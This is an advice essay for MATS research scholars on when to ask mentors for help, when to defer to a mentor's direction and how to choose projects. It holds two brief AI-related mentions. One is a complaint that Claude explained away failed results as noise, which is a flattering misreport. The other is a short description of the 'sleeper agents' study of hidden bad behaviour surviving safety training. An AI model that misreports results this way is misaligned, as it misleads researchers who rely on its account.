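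A commenter on the winter 2023–24 retrospective wondered whether this did too much for scholars. The commenter suggested that, as the programme went on, research managers should stop writing the reports and help scholars write their own. Scholars would then learn to handle the relationship with their supervisor, or "manage up", which the commenter considered one of the most important soft skills in research.

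The MATS staff member who replied agreed that the skill matters but was reluctant to spend much of the main programme on it, because scholars had only ten weeks to finish a project and could in theory learn soft skills elsewhere. The staff member suggested a workshop towards the end, or some practice during the extension. Another staff member described a compromise from the work with Perez, in which scholars edited the reports before they went out.

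The objection about time is fair for a formal report, but much weaker for a daily update that takes a few minutes to write. Scholars can easily report their research but may be less willing to report their troubles, because the mentor who reads the report also helps decide whether they get an extension. Rocket and colleagues found that this sometimes discouraged scholars from telling mentors about problems, and one mentor valued the research manager's updates as a check on "anything [my scholar] doesn't say directly to me". So it probably makes sense for research managers to keep reporting even when scholars write good updates themselves.

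## When should a scholar ask for help or follow the mentor's direction?

Some scholars take "high agency" to mean coping alone, so they keep quiet about their difficulties and make little use of the people around them. In *Tips for empirical alignment research*, Perez invites collaborators to book time on his calendar whenever they like and offers to tell them if they overdo it, which has "basically never happened". He says they usually book too few meetings, especially one-to-one. One of his Astra fellows agreed in a comment under the post that his collaborators at both Astra and MATS routinely do this. The mentors Akash interviewed also complained about scholars who tried to work everything out alone.

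Perez made, or nearly made, a similar mistake during an internship at DeepMind, which he recalls in *How I select alignment research projects*. He needed questions so hard that nobody knew the answers, to test ways of supervising AI systems. He looked through Google queries, found most of them too factual, and moved on to filtering much larger datasets. Then a colleague said this sounded difficult and asked whether he had tried getting a language model to write the questions. She sent him some examples right after the meeting, and he changed the project's direction that week.

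Perez had no obvious reason to ask for help, because the filtering might have worked eventually. He found the better method only because he was telling someone what he was doing.

### When is it worth asking?

A scholar can decide by comparing two amounts of time. They estimate how long it would take to solve the problem alone, then subtract something for what they would learn by doing so. What remains is the time that a good answer would save. Since the other person may not have a good answer, it makes sense to ask if

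p × (T − L) > C

where p is the chance of a useful answer, T is the expected time to solve the problem alone, L is the value of what the scholar would learn, in hours, and C is the cost of asking.

The numbers in this example are invented. A scholar's training run keeps crashing, and they expect to need two more days, or 16 hours, to find out why. That is 4% of a ten-week programme of 400 hours. If finding the fault themselves would teach them enough to save 4 hours later, an answer now would save a net 12 hours. The question takes 20 minutes to write, and someone else needs 10 minutes to answer it. Even if the scholar counts that person's time as ten times as valuable as their own, asking takes the equivalent of only two hours of the scholar's time. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a useful answer is better than one in six.

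Asking the mentor about a bug isn't worthwhile if the scholar could fix it alone in 40 minutes and would learn something worth 20 minutes by doing so. An answer would save only 20 minutes on balance, while the message would take up 30, even if the mentor's time counts the same as the scholar's.

T is hard to estimate. A scholar who expected a bug to take an hour and has already spent four on it will probably need more than another hour, because they have already tried the most likely explanations. It may help to write down an estimate before starting and to ask for help once the work has taken twice that long.

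L varies a lot too. A scholar loses very little by getting someone else to fix a graphics driver, but if someone else works out why each experiment failed, the scholar misses the practice they came to MATS for and will be just as stuck next time.

A scholar also loses time waiting for an answer, unless they have something else to do. According to the MATS page for experimental research, the mentor of an AI control stream typically replies to questions within two days, and the mentors of a cybersecurity stream reply within one. If replies take two days, a scholar who will need a decision on Thursday should ask by Tuesday, even if they aren't stuck yet.

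### Whom to ask, and how

In a tip for people founding charities, *Maybe ask for help more* recommends starting with existing tools and templates, and using AI for the first few questions to save human time for creativity and judgment. Asking AI first is good advice for error messages, because the scholar can try the answer and see whether the crash goes away, but it's less good for deciding whether a result is real. Kane complains in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* that Claude would report a score of two out of four and attribute the other two to noise. Kane was using models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better, but a scholar still can't check that sort of reassurance just by running the code again.

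Other scholars are usually easier to reach than the mentor. David Lindner told scholars on his earlier MATS page that they would discuss experiments and write code with one another day to day, and that he would be on Slack for quick feedback or anything blocking them. A research manager can help when a project has stalled and the scholar can't say exactly why. A scholar with a question about a safety paper may be able to ask one of its authors on the MATS Slack, since Kane is surprised when none of them are there.

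A good request covers what the scholar was trying to do, what happened, what they have already tried and what they need to know. For the crashing training run, it might look like this:

> I'm fine-tuning our model and the run always stops because it is out of memory. With a batch size of 8 it stops at step 200. I halved the batch size to 4, expecting that to fix it, and now it stops at step 400. The examples are in the same order both times. What should I check next? I can work on plots until about three o'clock.

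Writing the message may be enough to solve the problem. Both 200 batches of 8 and 400 batches of 4 come to 1,600 examples, so there is probably one very long example near that point. The scholar can check for it without sending the message.

### What to take straight to the mentor

A scholar who doubts the research question should tell the mentor right away. With six weeks, or 240 hours, of work left, even a 10% chance that the project isn't worth finishing means an average of 24 wasted hours, and the mentor may be able to resolve the doubt in ten minutes.

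Perez wants to hear quickly about trouble with a collaborator, and about anything private or urgent, by direct message or in a one-to-one meeting. He thinks he is good at solving problems once he knows about them, but finds it hard to guess what is wrong. He asks each collaborator to book a one-to-one every four weeks, even if there is nothing to discuss, because some problems don't come up in front of a group. He also wants to know what he is doing badly, and says that when one person mentions something, others have usually noticed it.

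Some mentors look for these problems themselves. Arthur Conmy, for instance, fairly often arranges extra meetings to check how scholars are doing. But scholars can't count on this, especially if their mentor works elsewhere. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, by a scholar from the summer 2023 cohort, describes working with a mentor on another continent. People naturally hide a lack of progress from a mentor who can't drop by their office, and the scholar wished the team had realised sooner that they could treat the mentor as a collaborator rather than a boss who needed reports.

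A scholar who has a problem with the mentor can go to the research manager, who represents MATS in many matters between mentors and scholars. MATS also has a feedback form that only its two executive directors can read, and another for its board.

### Who chooses the project?

Mentors usually have more say over the choice of project than over the daily work, as in Lindner's stream and the cybersecurity one. In the 2026 Google DeepMind stream listed on MATS's website, scholars rank the projects they like from a list, along with any preferred teammates or mentors, and the organisers try to satisfy as many people as possible.

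Other mentors give scholars more say in choosing their project. The AI control mentor proposes several projects but lets scholars pitch their own, as the Anthropic stream does. Abram Demski discusses possible topics with each scholar and aims to settle on one by the second week.

An easy project may be a good one for a scholar, even if it disappoints them. One commenter under *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* argued that new researchers overvalue ambitious projects. Repeating someone else's paper with better analysis sounds dull, but it can quickly make a newcomer an expert on a narrow subject. Another commenter had seen new graduate students at top computer science departments make the opposite mistake, but agreed that many early MATS scholars had been too ambitious.

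Good judgment about next steps is valuable in a scholar, but Conmy finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. So a scholar in Conmy's stream can reasonably ask which of three experiments looks best, though it is still better to suggest an answer when asking. The scholar should worry more about running the chosen experiment quickly.

Perez also gives beginners more structure than he gives experienced collaborators. He told his interviewers that following whatever looks promising works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks the one they have. He mostly advises them against splitting their time between projects. By his rough estimate, a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces close to nothing, because meetings, reading and keeping up with the work take up the time. At 30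 hours, about 10 are productive. On those figures, a scholar who divided a 40-hour week evenly between two projects would produce almost nothing on either.

Scholars can still try some things without permission. A sensible rule is to go ahead with anything that takes a day or less and is easy to undo, but to ask before spending a week on a new idea or changing what the project measures. High computing costs are another reason to ask. In Kane's cohort, a few scholars training models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) spent more than $40,000 on computing over three months, several times the standard budget.

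Scholars who disagree with the mentor's direction should say so before the team commits to it. After that, they should probably carry on with the agreed plan, as the Google DeepMind mentors expect, unless they have a new result or argument. A surprising result from an afternoon's experiment is a much better reason to reopen the question than still preferring one's own idea.

### How much should a beginner defer?

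Encouraging independence can go too far. If inexperienced researchers mostly learn from each other, they may repeat old mistakes and fill the field with naive opinions. If AI safety has made progress, then some people now know things worth teaching, and newcomers should usually start by accepting what those people tell them. On this view, the field needs more mentors who are willing to teach without worrying that deference is bad.

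MATS largely accepts this, and has generally not taken scholars without mentors. But it also sees a danger that everyone will absorb their mentor's views and nobody will question existing approaches. So it selects scholars who can learn how their mentor thinks, then gets them to examine their assumptions and argue with their peers.

That sequence seems right, but it leaves open when a scholar should move from one stage to the next. Perez's experience suggests there is little harm in deferring for a while. He has seen people learn a great deal from working with Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher with strong and controversial opinions, because they came away able to predict what Hendrycks would say. Others worked with Perez, decided they disagreed with his way of doing research, and left for something that suited them better. A scholar can follow a mentor's direction for 12 weeks and still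 ask for the reasons behind it, and those reasons will be more useful later than the direction itself.

Some education research from a very different setting also supports giving students freedom gradually. In *Sense of agency, gender, and students' perception in open-ended physics labs*, Kalender, Stein and Holmes (2020) studied an introductory honours course whose students mostly planned to major in physics. Students worked in groups of two or three over nine weeks of labs, and instructors gave them a little more control in each unit. In the last unit, they chose their own question and designed the whole investigation.

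Students rated statements such as "I am in control of setting the goals for the experiments" at the start and end of the course. The average score rose from 2.96 (88 responses) to 3.73 (66 responses), or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The final project was the most popular unit, and the most common reason students gave was the freedom they had in it. Kalender and colleagues suggest that students may have enjoyed this freedom, rather than finding it frustrating, because it grew with each unit and they were never fully on their own.

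This is fairly weak evidence for how to mentor a scholar. The study had no comparison group, and students who had just chosen their own projects would report more control. The survey also measured how much control students felt they had, not how well they could do physics. The two can differ. Kalender and colleagues cite earlier research in which students saw less value in self-guided classes than in traditional ones but learned more from them. The study does show that instructors can withdraw structure in steps without students resenting it, which is roughly what MATS hopes mentors will do.

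### Working hard on the wrong question

A scholar can also show plenty of initiative on a question that doesn't matter. In an interview, Perez described starting with quick experiments on topics that other people consider important. One commenter called this "a recipe for very mediocre projects", arguing that it would reliably produce papers, but that someone else would probably have done something similar anyway and that the work was unlikely to change how people think about AI or build it.

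Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. His approach makes sense if some existing research agendas are promising and too few people are working on them, because a fast team might then double the amount of good work on one of them. He agreed that it is the wrong approach if the existing agendas are poor. He has also worked backwards from a problem, as in the "sleeper agents" project, which tested whether safety training could remove hidden bad behaviour from a model. It came about partly because his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of failure would be worth demonstrating.

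Researchers disagree about whether AI safety has a greater shortage of ideas or of people to carry them out, and a scholar is unlikely to settle that in 12 weeks. But a scholar can check whether their own project matters before working on it for months. Perez writes a two-page document describing the problem, why it matters, a possible solution and the experiments he would run, then sends it to people whose judgment he respects. Often the most useful comment at this stage is that the project wouldn't be very important even if it were extremely successful.

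It's harder to stop a project that is going moderately well. Perez warns that such a project can take up a lot of time without ever producing a clear result. He finds it easier to drop a project when he has a better alternative in mind, and suggests that junior researchers talk to other people about promising directions, since this takes much less time than running the experiments.

### When mentors and scholars expect different things

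Some scholars struggle because they misunderstand what their mentor wants. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* reports that in the summer 2023 cohort, some mentors wanted engineers to implement experiments, others wanted assistants to help develop an agenda, and others wanted people who could find their own line of research. Several scholars struggled at first because they waited for direction from mentors who expected them to find it themselves. Others wanted more freedom but seemed to receive a ready-made project. Some mentors had not clearly explained what they expected.

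Some of the scholars who waited may just have had a mentor who communicated badly, so waiting doesn't necessarily show that they lacked agency. According to the same post, programmes choose mentors far more for their research than for their mentoring. Few people learn to supervise well by being good at research. A mentor who praises independence should still tell scholars which decisions are theirs.

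Mentors who praise agency can also end up favouring scholars who are already confident. Kalender and colleagues note that when one student takes charge of a group, the others may not feel free to make decisions, and they cite research in which women in physics labs ended up with less empowering roles. In their own survey, they found no gender difference at the start or end of the course. But in a team of two or three scholars, the one who talks most in the weekly meeting isn't necessarily the one who worked out what to do next. A mentor who wants to know who did could ask each scholar separately.

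Scholars can prevent some of this by asking early. The post recommends talking to people who have worked with the mentor before, and a commenter adds that many mentors will describe how they work if asked, though they may not volunteer it. One junior mentor described their approach in the comments, offering to review code and spend regular time in the office, but warning that anyone who wanted to develop ideas entirely from scratch should probably choose someone else. In the first week, a scholar might ask which decisions the mentor wants to hear about in advance, how quickly they usually answer messages, and how long to stay stuck before writing to them.
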